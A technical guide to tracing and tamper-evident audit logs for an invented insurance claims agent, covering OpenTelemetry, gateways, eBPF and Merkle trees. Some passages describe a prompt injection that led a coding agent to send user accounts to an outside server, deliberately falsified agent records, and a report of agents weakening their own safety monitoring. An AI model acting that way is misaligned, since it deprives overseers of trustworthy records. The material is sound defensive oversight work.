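1. **Register every release.** A release is one exact combination of model, settings, instructions, tools, policy wordings, search index and limits. Its entry in the register gives the version of each part, the test report, the name of the approver, and the dates when the release started and stopped.
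2. **Stamp every run.** When a run starts, the software writes the release number and the versions of the parts it has actually loaded into the trace. It shouldn't copy them from a configuration file, which may list what someone meant to install. (The next section covers the fields that hold this data.)
3. **Stamp the documents the agent reads.** An index can properly contain several wordings of one clause, since customers with older policies may still need the older text. The version of the index alone therefore won't expose the hire car fault. Each passage that the search returns needs its own version number.
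4. **Compare the run with the register.** Software checks that the insurer had approved this combination on that date, that each action stayed within the limits, and that every required step took place. If the data for a check is missing, the result should be "unknown", and someone should follow it up.
5. **Treat a change as a new release.** Vepuri advises that material changes to models, prompts, data sources or tools should trigger new tests. A corrected spelling mistake in the instructions may need only a quick test, but it should still get a new version number.

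Settings belong in the stamp because they can matter as much as the choice of model. Many models have an adjustable "reasoning effort", which controls how much text they work through before answering. When Kelly and colleagues lowered it from high to low on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the strict score fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. A stamp with only the model's name would not show which setting was used.

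The example comparison below uses the invented claim, and all its other details are invented too. It assumes that the customer renewed the policy on 1 February 2026 and that version 8 of the wording applies to renewals from 1 January.

| Check | Register entry for release 12 | Run on 10 March | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | Dated model version, high effort | Same | Match |
| Instructions | Version 31 | Version 31 | Match |
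| Payment without approval | Up to €2,000 | €1,400 | Within limit |
| Refusal without approval | Up to €500 | €450 | Within limit |
| Wording for this customer | Version 8 | Version 7 | Breach |

The last check takes slightly more work than the others because the software has to look up the customer's renewal date to determine which wording applies. A simple rule such as "always use the newest wording" would catch this fault but would wrongly flag customers whose older policies were still running. The same check could stop the letter if it ran before the letter was sent, as the later section on live monitoring discusses.

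The method depends on the register being correct. If nobody had entered version 8, the comparison would have passed the refusal. Software also can't check every limit. It can check that a refusal is below €500, but people have to review samples of the agent's work to judge whether it treats customers fairly.

### Five faults and where they show up

The superseded wording needs both sources, but other faults appear in only one of them, or in neither. The examples are all invented.

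| Fault | Design documents | Trace | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search returns a superseded wording | List version 8 for this customer | Shows version 7, which looks like any other clause | Both together |
| The agent refuses a €700 item without approval | Set the limit at €500 | Shows the refusal and no approval | Both together |
| Nobody tested the agent on photographed receipts | Test report covers typed documents only | Shows ordinary runs, some with misread amounts | Design documents |
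| The agent pays the same invoice twice | Describe the payment tool correctly | Shows two payments for one invoice | Trace |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Still name the approved model | Shows the same model name as before | Neither, without a separate test |

The untested receipts are a realistic worry because, in Kelly and colleagues' test, 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, and reading text in images was among the models' weaker skills. An insurer can spot this gap before any customer sends a photograph by comparing the test report with the kinds of evidence customers submit.

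The supplier's change is the hardest of the five, though it is sometimes visible. Kelly and colleagues, for example, left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their main results because Google had retired it and was routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. An insurer that stamped only the name it requested would have recorded the wrong model. Many suppliers return the name of the model that answered, so the stamp should include both the requested and returned names. Requesting a dated version, where the supplier offers one, also helps because a general name may later point to a newer model.

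None of that helps if the model changes but its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to check for this. Every hour, the researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses at which suppliers offer a particular model) and asked for one token back, along with the probabilities the model had given to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over neighbouring 24-hour periods and flagged only jumps far above the normal variation.

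Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, or roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The test would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at the prices they used, so cost is not a good reason to skip it. But it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and no provider confirmed a change. It also works only on endpoints that return probabilities, which made up 23% of those they could reach on the marketplace OpenRouter.

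*AgentProv* (2026) uses an agent's choice of tools instead. It puts the model in set situations, records which tools the model picks, and compares the pattern with that of a trusted reference. This caught the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested. An insurer that rents a closed model would probably have to build the reference from its own earlier calls to the model, so it should collect them when it approves the release.

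If such a test raised an alarm on 3 March, a week before the hire car letter, the insurer would know that its test report might no longer describe the model that handled the claim. It should mark release 12 as unconfirmed from that date and run the approval tests again. It could then use the stamps to list every claim decided in the meantime.

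## Recording a run from the first input to the final action

Checking a run against the register of releases works only if the trace contains every step. In the invented motor claim, the agent's software probably ran on one server and the search index on another, while an outside supplier ran the model and the payment went through a system the insurer had used for years. Each of these systems can keep its own log, and tracing joins their entries into one record.

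### How separate steps become one trace

Tracing is older than AI agents, and engineers use it for any service that runs across several machines. On the invented claim it would work like this:

1. **Create an identifier.** When the claim arrives, the software generates a random 128-bit number for the trace. The number is so long that two runs will practically never share one.
2. **Open the first span.** This span covers the whole run. It has a start time and a shorter identifier of its own.
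3. **Nest the others inside it.** Each new step opens a span that contains the trace identifier and the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. A viewer can later rebuild the tree from these parent identifiers, even if the clocks on two servers disagree.
4. **Pass the identifiers on.** Before the agent's software calls another service, it attaches the trace identifier and the current span's identifier to the request. The other service reads them and opens its own spans underneath.
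5. **Close and send.** When a step ends, the software adds the end time and the result, and sends the span to storage.

The usual format for the fourth step is W3C Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. It adds one line to a web request, for example (with invented numbers):

`traceparent: 00-7c1e0b52a94f4d3e8f6021d5b3a7c9e4-a1b2c3d4e5f60718-01`

The first two digits give the version of the format. The long number identifies the trace, the shorter one identifies the span that made the request, and the final 01 means the caller is recording this trace.

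Every service along the way has to read that line and pass it on. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Conventions exist for passing the trace identifiers across MCP, but Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, cautions that not every MCP implementation follows them yet. The same problem arises when agents call each other. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write their own log, so anyone following a request has to join the logs afterwards. Passing the trace identifiers through A2A, the protocol the agents use to communicate, would remove that work.

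A claim can also pause. If a claims handler approves a letter three days after the agent drafted it, no request is still open to carry the identifiers, so the software has to store them with the waiting task and reload them when the task resumes. If the claim takes several runs, each can have its own trace under the shared conversation identifier.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides common formats and software for telemetry. Its "semantic conventions" fix the names of spans and of the fields inside them, so that one company's tools can read what another's produced. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls, searches and tools, while OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agent as a whole. The main fields are these:

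| Span | Usual fields, where available | Fields a company must switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent (`invoke_agent`) | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; data source | Instructions, messages in and out |
| Model call (`chat`) | Model requested, model that answered, settings, tokens used, reason for stopping | Instructions, full input and output, tool descriptions |
| Search (`retrieval`) | Data source | Search text, documents returned |
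| Tool call (`execute_tool`) | Tool's name and type, identifier of the call | Arguments sent, result returned |

Almost everything that matters about the refused hire car is in the right-hand column. With the default settings, the trace would show that the agent searched the policy wordings and later used the payment tool, but not which clause the search returned or how much the agent paid.

Even with content recording switched on, the trace may not show which version of a document the agent received. Under the conventions, it should include at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document that a search returns, but it need not include a version. If the insurer's index used one identifier for both wordings of the hire car clause, the trace would look the same whichever wording the agent received, so the insurer has to add the version number itself.

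Stored notes have a similar weakness. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that OpenTelemetry spans do not capture how up to date an agent's memory is, and that an outdated note at step 3 may not cause a visible failure until step 18. An insurer whose agent keeps notes between runs should therefore record when the agent wrote each one.

There are good reasons for leaving content out by default, since prompts and replies are large and often contain personal data. OpenTelemetry describes three options, which are to record no content, to put it on the spans, or to store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. It recommends the third for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data. This would suit the insurer, because an engineer looking into slow searches could then see the timings without opening a customer's medical report. (The next section covers redaction.)

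The conventions are still changing. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository, and the old page is now a short notice titled *Moved*. According to Wang, the new repository still listed their status as "Development" in August and had no official release as of August 21. The old definitions are now deprecated only because they moved.

An unfinished standard is still worth using, since the alternative is usually a format that only one supplier's tools can read. But field names have already changed between versions, and older recording packages keep sending the old names unless someone sets an option. The insurer should therefore store the version of the conventions with each trace. A customer could sue over the hire car letter until the end of 2029, and without the version, someone reading the trace three years later may have to guess what a field meant.

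### The invented claim as a tree of spans

This is a shortened trace of the run on 10 March 2026. All the details are invented, and the notes on the right come from content fields that the insurer switched on.

```
invoke_agent motor_claims             release 12
├── chat                              asks for the customer's policy
├── execute_tool get_policy           renewed 1 February 2026
├── chat                              asks for the hire car clause
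├── execute_tool search_wordings
│   └── retrieval policy_wordings     hire car clause, VERSION 7, score 0.91
├── chat                              asks for a check of the repair bill
├── execute_tool check_repair_price   €1,400, within normal range
├── chat                              requests payment of €1,400 and a
│                                     letter refusing €450
├── execute_tool send_payment         €1,400
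│   └── POST /payments                accepted, on the payment server
└── execute_tool send_letter          cites the hire car clause
```

The tree has 12 spans. A full run might have 40, with added database queries, network requests, and model calls to read the receipts and photographs.

The indentation shows which span started which. The search tool started the retrieval, and the payment tool started the request on the payment server. The indentation does not show that the retrieval caused the refusal. A later section explains how to test that.

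### Recording inside the agent's code

Developers most often record a run from inside the agent's own software. They can write the recording code themselves or install a package that hooks into the software they already use. Greptime (2026), a database company, shows that one line of code is enough to record a Python program's calls to OpenAI's models, although recording the content of those calls requires a separate setting.

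Code inside the agent can record what a step means to the business. It can note that a passage is version 7 of a clause, that €450 is a refusal, or that the software dropped two old messages to save space. This information is visible from outside the agent only if it appears in a message.

In *AgentOps*, Dong, Lu and Zhu (2024) reviewed 17 tools for this kind of work and used them to build a taxonomy of what developers should trace throughout an agent's life, including goals, plans and tools. (One of the products is also called AgentOps.) They map an agent's run as nested spans, much like the tree above. All 15 tools in their feature comparison offered tracing, but only eight offered prompt management, which includes tracking prompt versions. The review covers the tools' features but not their speed, and the products have changed since 2024.

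*AgentTrace* (2026) goes further by recording the agent's reasoning steps, plans and reflections in separate spans, nested among the ordinary ones. It exports them through OpenTelemetry, so existing tools can display them. For the invented claim, such a span might contain model output stating that the policy excludes hire cars. That would help an investigator, but it would still be a model-generated account of the reasons for the decision.

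However, this kind of recording depends on the developers. If someone adds a tool and forgets to instrument it, the tool produces no span of its own. Even a well-instrumented agent can start another program whose actions the recording code does not capture.

### Recording at a gateway

A gateway is a server that sits between the agent and the services it uses. The agent sends its model requests and tool calls to the gateway, which records and forwards them. One gateway can serve every agent in a company, including those bought from outside, and people who didn't build the agents can run it. Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway.

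A gateway records the whole text sent to the model, which for the invented claim includes the superseded clause. The clause appears as a few sentences in a long message, and the record won't identify it as version 7 unless the search tool is also behind the gateway or the insurer prints the version number in the text. The gateway also can't record how the software chose or shortened the material before sending it, or anything that bypasses the gateway, such as a direct database connection.

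Routing each call through the gateway also adds a delay, though it is normally small compared with the seconds a model may need to answer. If the gateway fails, every agent behind it may stop. The insurer would have to decide in advance whether its claims agent should then wait or carry on unrecorded, and waiting is the better choice for an agent that sends payments.

### Recording from the operating system

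Every program has to go through the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. On Linux, engineers can observe these requests without changing the agent's code by using eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to record the agent's traffic with the model and the files, programs and network connections that the agent uses. It reads the traffic inside the encryption library, where the text is still readable. It links the two records by tracking which program started which, by looking for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and by matching details that appear in both, such as a filename. A second language model then checks the combined record for anything suspicious.

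In one test, a coding agent had to build a program whose documentation pointed to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent a file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence and merged 521 events into 37, and the second model identified the attack. A recorder inside the agent's code might have shown only that a script ran successfully.

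Zheng and colleagues also measured how much recording with AgentSight slows an agent, using Claude Code on three coding tasks. It added 3.4% to the time for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a program, an average of 2.9%. The exact figures are uncertain because they ran each task only three times each with and without AgentSight, and model response times vary anyway. Still, at 3%, a claim that takes 40 seconds to process would take about a second longer.

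The paper overstates its case when it says the links between the two streams "definitively establish causal relationships". Timing is a reasonable clue when one agent is working on a machine, but if an insurer's server handles 20 claims at once, several model replies could arrive within the same half-second.

OpenTelemetry now has its own recorder of this kind and announced version 1.0.0 on 30 October (OpenTelemetry, 2026). It can record calls to models and MCP tools and pass trace identifiers between services automatically. But eBPF can't work out business events or fields specific to one application, such as the version of a policy clause, by itself, so OpenTelemetry recommends recording these in the code.

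Research systems increasingly try to combine several of these views. *ExecWeave* (2026) tracks provenance (the recorded links between a result and the steps behind it) across layers of a system. It notes that commercial products such as LangSmith and W&B Weave focus on what the instrumented application does. The table shows what recording at each place would add for a claims agent.

| Event | In the agent's code | At a gateway | From the operating system |
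|---|---|---|---|
| The search returns version 7 of the clause | Yes, if developers add the version | As text in the model's input | As text in the model's input |
| The software shortens the text before a model call | Yes, if developers record it | Only the shortened text | Only the shortened text |
| A script started by the agent opens a customer's file | Usually only the start of the script | No | Yes |
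| The agent pays €1,400 | Yes | Yes, if the payment tool is behind the gateway | The connection, but perhaps not the amount |
| The model reasons on the supplier's servers | Only what the supplier returns | Only what the supplier returns | Only what the supplier returns |
| A claims handler phones the garage | No | No | No |

The invented insurer should start by recording in the code, because the fault lies in a field that only the code can label. A gateway is a good second source, since it can expose model calls that the developers forgot to record. Operating-system recording is most valuable for agents that write and run their own programs, which a claims agent probably shouldn't do.

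### What all three places miss

Some suppliers withhold the text a model generates before answering, or return only a summary of it. Wang notes that the conventions' agent spans don't expose a model's private reasoning. The insurer may see that the model used 3,000 tokens (an invented figure) before it refused the hire car, but be unable to read any of them. If the supplier also runs tools on its own servers, such as a web search, the insurer depends on the supplier to report what those tools returned.

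Researchers have tried to fill this gap after the run ends. *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for models that answer directly, without written reasoning. Asking such a model to explain itself during the run changes its input and can change its answer. The paper cites research in which accuracy on some tasks fell by as much as 36% when models had to write out their reasoning.

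Watson therefore leaves the original agent unchanged and gives its input and output to a second agent with the same model and settings, which writes several lines of reasoning that could connect them. Watson then hides parts of the original input one at a time, runs the model again, and measures how much the probabilities of the output tokens shift. A larger shift means the hidden part mattered more. Another model rejects any reasoning that ignores the influential parts or dwells on the unimportant ones.

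Rombaut and colleagues tried Watson on multiple-choice questions and on two coding agents, and report that the results helped people find and correct errors. If the input to the hire car decision had 30 parts, hiding each of them once would take 30 extra model calls, plus more to write and judge the reasoning. Doing this for every decision would add at least 300,000 calls a month for the invented insurer, so Watson makes more sense for disputed claims. Watson also needs token probabilities, which many suppliers don't return. An insurer that uses it should label the result as a reconstruction and store it apart from the trace, because nobody recorded that reasoning on 10 March.

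People also leave gaps in the record. Suppose the claims handler phoned the garage, heard that the repair took two days, and corrected the hire dates in the claims system. The next time the agent ran, it would read the new dates as if they were the original ones. The claims system can record who changed the dates and when, but it will only hold the reason if the handler writes it down. A required "reason for change" box would fill this gap better than any tracing software.

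### Storage, and when a sample is enough

Companies often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. For the invented insurer, the saving would be small. If each of its 10,000 monthly claims produces 40 spans of 5 KB, the total is:

10,000 × 40 × 5 KB = 2,000,000 KB = 2 GB a month

Keeping every trace for 46 months, roughly the period in which the hire car customer can sue, would take 92 GB, which fits on a phone. An insurer with a million claims a month would need 200 GB a month, which is still manageable.

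The 5 KB average assumes that long texts are stored elsewhere. An agent resends its accumulated text with every model call, so recording each call in full stores the same text many times. With n calls, an opening text of c tokens and d new tokens before each later call, the agent sends n × c + d × n(n − 1)/2 tokens in total. For 10 calls, 8,000 opening tokens and 1,000 new tokens before each later one, the total is 125,000 tokens. At about four bytes per token, this is 500 KB a claim, or 5 GB a month. The last call contains all the text sent, in only 17,000 tokens, so storing each piece once and having the spans point to it takes about 0.7 GB a month.

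Photographs need much more space. Five 3 MB photographs per claim would add 150 GB a month. The insurer has to keep them in the claim file anyway, so the trace needs only a reference to the exact file the model received.

Commercial observability services often cost much more per gigabyte than plain storage, which is the better argument for sampling. In head sampling, the software decides at the start of a run whether to keep the trace, often at random. In tail sampling, it waits until the run ends and keeps the trace only if it meets some condition, typically that it shows an error or a long delay.

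A random 10% sample would have had a 90% chance of dropping the hire car trace, and a rule that keeps only errors and slow runs would have dropped it because nothing failed. If the old wording had affected 30 customers, the 10% sample would have had a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one of their traces, so a careful reviewer might have discovered the fault. But on average the insurer would have had no trace for 27 of the 30 people it had underpaid.

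Sampling is reasonable for questions about the system as a whole, such as how long searches take, and for agents whose work staff can easily check against the original. A company should keep a full trace whenever an agent pays, refuses or changes something that a person may dispute. It can keep the complete set in its own archive and send only a sample to an expensive analysis service. Similarly, under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software that uploads content to separate storage should run whether or not the span is in the sample.

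### How gaps arise and how to find them

Even an insurer that decides to keep everything will have incomplete traces, partly because of flaws in the recording packages. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, compared packages that are meant to follow the conventions. Some replaced the standard field names with their own, one recorded every number as text, and another put tool calls into the parent span instead of giving them their own spans. When a field name is wrong, the dashboard displays a zero instead of an error. Groves works for Datadog, which competes with some of the products, and the packages may have improved since the talk in May, but the advice to inspect the raw spans is sound for any vendor's software.

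Groves recommends Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool that compares fields with the official list. Wert, writing for the software company Elastic, describes a related project, the Instrumentation Score, which rates the quality of telemetry. These tools are good at finding malformed data, but they may not detect a missing policy version, because the conventions don't require one. The insurer therefore also has to write its own checks.

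Lost context is easy to detect. If a message queue drops the line with the identifiers, the payment server starts a new trace that doesn't link the payment to the agent run. Software can look for spans whose parent is missing, and for payment spans with no agent run above them.

Retries are harder to interpret. If the payment server accepts the €1,400 but its reply gets lost, the agent's software sends the request again. The trace may then show two requests for one payment, or a single span that hides both attempts. Each attempt should have its own span with an attempt number, and all attempts should share one payment reference, which the server can use to avoid paying twice. A single attempt can also produce two spans if both the agent framework and an added package record it, which Groves gives as a common cause of duplicates.

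**Truncated content** does the most damage to an explanation. Storage systems limit the size of a field, and the conventions allow recording software to shorten messages. Insurance clauses often put their exceptions at the end, so a cut could remove the sentence that decided the claim. If the supplier counted 17,000 input tokens but the stored instructions, messages and tool descriptions come to only 9,000, part of the input is missing from the record.

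Missing steps can often be detected from the steps around them. When a model requests a tool, its output contains an identifier for the call, and the tool's span should have the same identifier. If no span matches, either the tool never ran or nobody recorded it. Each model input should also equal the previous input plus the model's output and the tool's result, unless the software recorded that it had shortened the text. Anything extra came from a step that is not in the trace.

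All of these checks compare one part of a trace with another, so they can't detect that a whole trace is missing. In a post of November 2026, OpenTelemetry notes that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. To tell the difference, the insurer needs a count from a system that doesn't depend on the tracing software. If the payment ledger lists 9,640 payments by the agent in March and the traces contain 9,631 (both figures are invented), staff have nine payments to look for. They should also check the number of letters against the traces, since a full refusal produces no payment.

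The insurer should run these comparisons every day so that staff can look for missing data while it may still exist, because a supplier may delete its own logs within weeks. If staff recover a span, they should add it to the trace with its source and the date of recovery. If they can't, they should mark the trace "incomplete" and name the missing step, so that nobody later assumes the agent skipped it.

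## Keeping the record trustworthy and lawful

Daily comparisons find entries that went missing by accident, but they offer little protection against deliberate edits. Suppose the customer in the invented claim complains on 24 March 2026, two weeks after the refusal. A manager at the insurer could ask a database administrator to change "version 7" to "version 8" in the trace's search entry. The refusal would then look like a single misreading of the right clause, and nobody would think to check other customers' claims.

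An ordinary log is a file or a database table, so an administrator can make that change in seconds without leaving a mark. Even an honest insurer can't show that nobody did so. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log its operator can edit is adequate for debugging, where the same people write and read it, but not for an audit.

### Write-once storage and hash chains

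The simplest protection is write-once storage, which prevents files from being changed or deleted before a set date. It would have stopped the administrator on 24 March. But the insurer chooses the settings, so an outsider has to rely on the insurer or the storage company to confirm that the protection was on. Entries are also unprotected until they reach the store.

With a hash chain, an examiner can check the entries themselves. A hash function turns data of any length into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. Changing one character gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. In a chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

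hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and ‖ means "joined to". *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, builds its audit log this way. The software must always write the content in the same format, because "1400" and "1400.00" are the same amount but have different hashes.

If the administrator changes the search entry, its content no longer matches its hash. If the administrator also recalculates that hash, the link to the next entry breaks. A checking program can recompute the chain from the start and report the first break.

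Deletions at the end of the chain are harder to detect because no later entry depends on the missing ones. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a design for agents that work across organisations. When researchers tested its log, they could detect every kind of edit they tried except the deletion of the last entries, because nothing recorded how long the log should be.

An insurer that controls the whole log can change an entry and then rebuild the log. *AuditWeave* (2026), a library for recording AI-assisted work, writes about 44,600 chained entries per second on one processor core. At that speed, the hypothetical insurer could rebuild a month's 400,000 entries in about nine seconds.

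### Merkle trees

Someone outside the insurer therefore has to hold something that the insurer can't change later. Handing over the log itself every day would expose all the customers' claims. The insurer can instead use a Merkle tree, which condenses any number of log entries into one hash, called the root, that is safe to share. The insurer can later prove that a particular entry was among those used to compute the root.

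The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one hash is left:

leaf = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ entry)

node = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

These rules come from Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Logging software such as Quipu-Log follows the rules exactly. The first byte differs so that nobody can pass off a node as an entry. The method is well proven at scale, since Certificate Transparency now protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026).

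Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so the example below uses a toy function. It combines a left number L and a right number R by keeping the last two digits of 3L + 7R. The log has only four entries, with invented hashes.

```
                 root 70
               /         \
            45             5
           /  \          /   \
         17    42      63     88
     policy  search  payment  letter
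```

To prove that the search entry is in the log, the insurer hands over the entry, its position and two hashes, 17 and 5. The customer's expert already has the root from an independent source and checks the proof as follows:

1. Hash the search entry, which gives 42.
2. Combine it with 17 on the left: 3 × 17 + 7 × 42 = 345, which gives 45.
3. Combine that with 5 on the right: 3 × 45 + 7 × 5 = 170, which gives 70. This matches the root.

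If the administrator had changed the version, the search entry's hash would be different, say 58. The second step would give 57 and the third would give 6, so the proof would fail. The expert has seen nothing of the payment or the letter except a number.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each level has half as many hashes as the one below it. The insurer's 400,000 monthly spans fall between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, so a proof needs at most 19 hashes. With SHA-256, that is 19 × 32 = 608 bytes. Sending the hashes of all the spans would take 12.8 MB. If the number of spans doubled, each proof would grow by one hash.

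### Signatures, timestamps and receipts

The root protects the log only if the insurer can't replace it. A digital signature helps a little. The insurer signs the root with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This prevents outsiders from forging a root and makes it hard for the insurer to disown one. But the insurer still has the key, so it can sign a new root on 24 March and put the old date on it.

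To close that gap, the insurer sends the root to an outside timestamping authority, which adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. The authority receives only the 32-byte root, so it learns nothing about the claims.

Suppose the insurer does this every hour, and the search on 10 March was at 14:20. The root stamped at 15:00 covers it. If the customer's lawyer asks whether someone wrote the entry after the complaint, the insurer can show that it existed in exactly that form by 15:00 on the day of the decision. Somebody could still have changed it in the 40 minutes before the stamp, so a shorter interval gives stronger evidence. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, a "qualified" timestamp is one from an officially approved provider. Courts presume that its time is accurate and that the data has not changed since.

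A dishonest insurer could keep two different logs from the start, have both stamped, and in a dispute show one to the customer and the other to the supervisor. Engineers call this equivocation. A transparency service prevents it by keeping a single public sequence of signed statements, provided people check the service. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, March 2026), an internet standard, describes how such a service registers a statement and returns a receipt, which includes a proof like the one above. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline. Microsoft, which runs a service of this kind, has the verifier recompute the root from the proof and then check the signature on it, so that a carelessly written program can't accept a value the service supplied without checking it.

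In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested the layers one at a time. They tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits, missing only the one to the final entry. Adding Merkle trees exposed all ten. Neither layer exposed any of ten alternative versions of the log, because each version was internally consistent. Comparing these versions with roots published on a blockchain exposed them all. These results follow almost directly from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

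Their system builds a tree for every 100 entries and links the roots:

Rₜ = SHA-256(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Mₜ is the root of batch t, and Rₜ is the value that goes on the blockchain. If someone removes a whole batch, the next link no longer matches. At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, publishing 400,000 entries this way would cost about $9 on a cheap secondary network and about $27,500 on Ethereum's main network.

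Bindschaedler and colleagues see a case for a blockchain when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on a neutral third party. They accept that a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on one. A European insurer, its supervisor and its customers share a legal system that recognises such authorities, so the insurer probably doesn't need a blockchain.

### Attesting the software that writes the log

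So far, the insurer can show that nobody changed an entry after the stamp. An examiner may also want to know which program wrote it, since someone could have installed a version of the recorder that leaves out refusals.

Some processors can calculate a hash of the software they load and sign it with a key built into the hardware. The examiner compares that hash with the hash of a published version that experts have reviewed. This is attestation. (Birkholz and colleagues note that the word can also mean a formal statement that something meets a requirement, so a contract should specify which is meant.)

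With attestation, the insurer could show that the reviewed recorder was running on 10 March. But if the developers forgot to make the recorder log a clause's version, the hardware would still certify the flawed program. The method would also fail if someone stole the hardware key or if activity bypassed the attested program.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave attestation to future work. *Right to History* cites an older design that put an append-only log inside trusted hardware and slowed a group of cooperating servers by about 4%. This suggests that the slowdown can be small, although those servers weren't running agents.

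### How common these protections are, and what they cost

Few agent systems seem to have tamper-evident or attested traces. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do, and the descriptions of the tracing systems they compared did not report such traces. A system could still have them without its description mentioning them, and the review may have missed some works because it found them by following citations from 15 starting points.

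*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result from source code. A language model examined 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent, and found none. A model from a second company also found none and agreed with the first on 15 of the 16 detailed verdicts. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but the agent's own software wrote it.

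The reason is unlikely to be cost. Three systems published between July and November 2026 reported how long the protection takes:

| System | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AuditWeave* | Hash-chained recording on one core | About 22 microseconds per entry |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Chain, Merkle trees and preparation for a blockchain | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry |
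| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All security checks for a request with one tool call, including signatures | About 174 microseconds per request |

For the invented insurer, the second row would mean about 19 seconds of computing and 205 MB of storage a month. *AuditWeave* takes 93 times as long as adding an item to a plain list in memory, but the delay is still tiny compared with a one-second model call. The tests were small, mostly with artificial workloads on a single machine, and *Agent Trust Infrastructure* did not test thousands of agents at once. Staff time is probably the larger expense, since someone has to guard the keys, check the stamps and investigate every failed proof.

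### What a valid proof leaves open

Merkle proofs for all 40 recorded spans of a claim can't show that no span was left out. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing two possible histories. The agent's log for March contains the same signed entries in both, but in the second the agent also sent a letter without recording it. Every signature and timestamp is valid in both. An auditor who reads only that log must reach the same verdict on both histories, and so can't conclude that the log is complete.

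In Zhao's constructed example, an agent's signed log contains three emails and passes every check, while the company's mail server shows four. The extra email doesn't prove that the log is incomplete, because a person might have sent it from the same account. The server should therefore also record which program sent each message.

An entry can also be false even if no one has altered it since it was written. Dai and colleagues made a coding agent's software falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs, the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The record's hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

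A record can be incomplete without anyone intending to deceive. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, without changes. In 19 of 28 runs, its record lacked tool calls that the model had requested. The software accepts only one request at a time, so if the model made several, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Timestamping the record would have left this gap in place.

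Reading a record carefully is a much less reliable way to detect alterations than comparing it with a second record. Dai and colleagues made one alteration to each of 115 records and asked three language models and a panel of people to find the altered ones. The best model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. The panel, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones.

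And even a complete and true record wouldn't show that the decision was right.

### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

A record is much less useful as evidence if the agent it describes can change it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring in two recent cases while carrying out ordinary tasks. An agent with broad permissions might delete old logs because someone asked it to free disk space, without intending to hide anything.

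The recorder should therefore run under a separate account, preferably on a separate machine. The agent may send entries to it but should have no permission to read, change or delete them, to switch off the recorder, or to use the signing key. *aiAuthZ*, for example, keeps the audit log, keys and rules off the machine that runs the agent. The same separation should apply to people. The manager responsible for the claims agent should not also administer the log, because that manager could then alter the record of the agent's decisions.

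The insurer still needs the recording code inside the agent, but it also needs another source. Dai and colleagues put a second recorder outside the agent's software. It logged all traffic with the model, as well as the programs started and files changed. Each agent ran in a closed network whose only exit led through the recorder, and in 84 runs no attempt to bypass it succeeded.

The researchers then compared the two records in both directions. Anything only in the outside record was an omission, and anything only in the agent's record was an invention or a change. With rules fixed before the runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. The search for inventions and changes raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tests covered short coding tasks, so an insurer would have to write and test its own rules. The outside record took up between 1.08 and 2.78 times as much space as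 the records it checked, depending on the storage method. For the hypothetical insurer's 2 GB of monthly traces, the outside record would take up about 2 to 6 GB.

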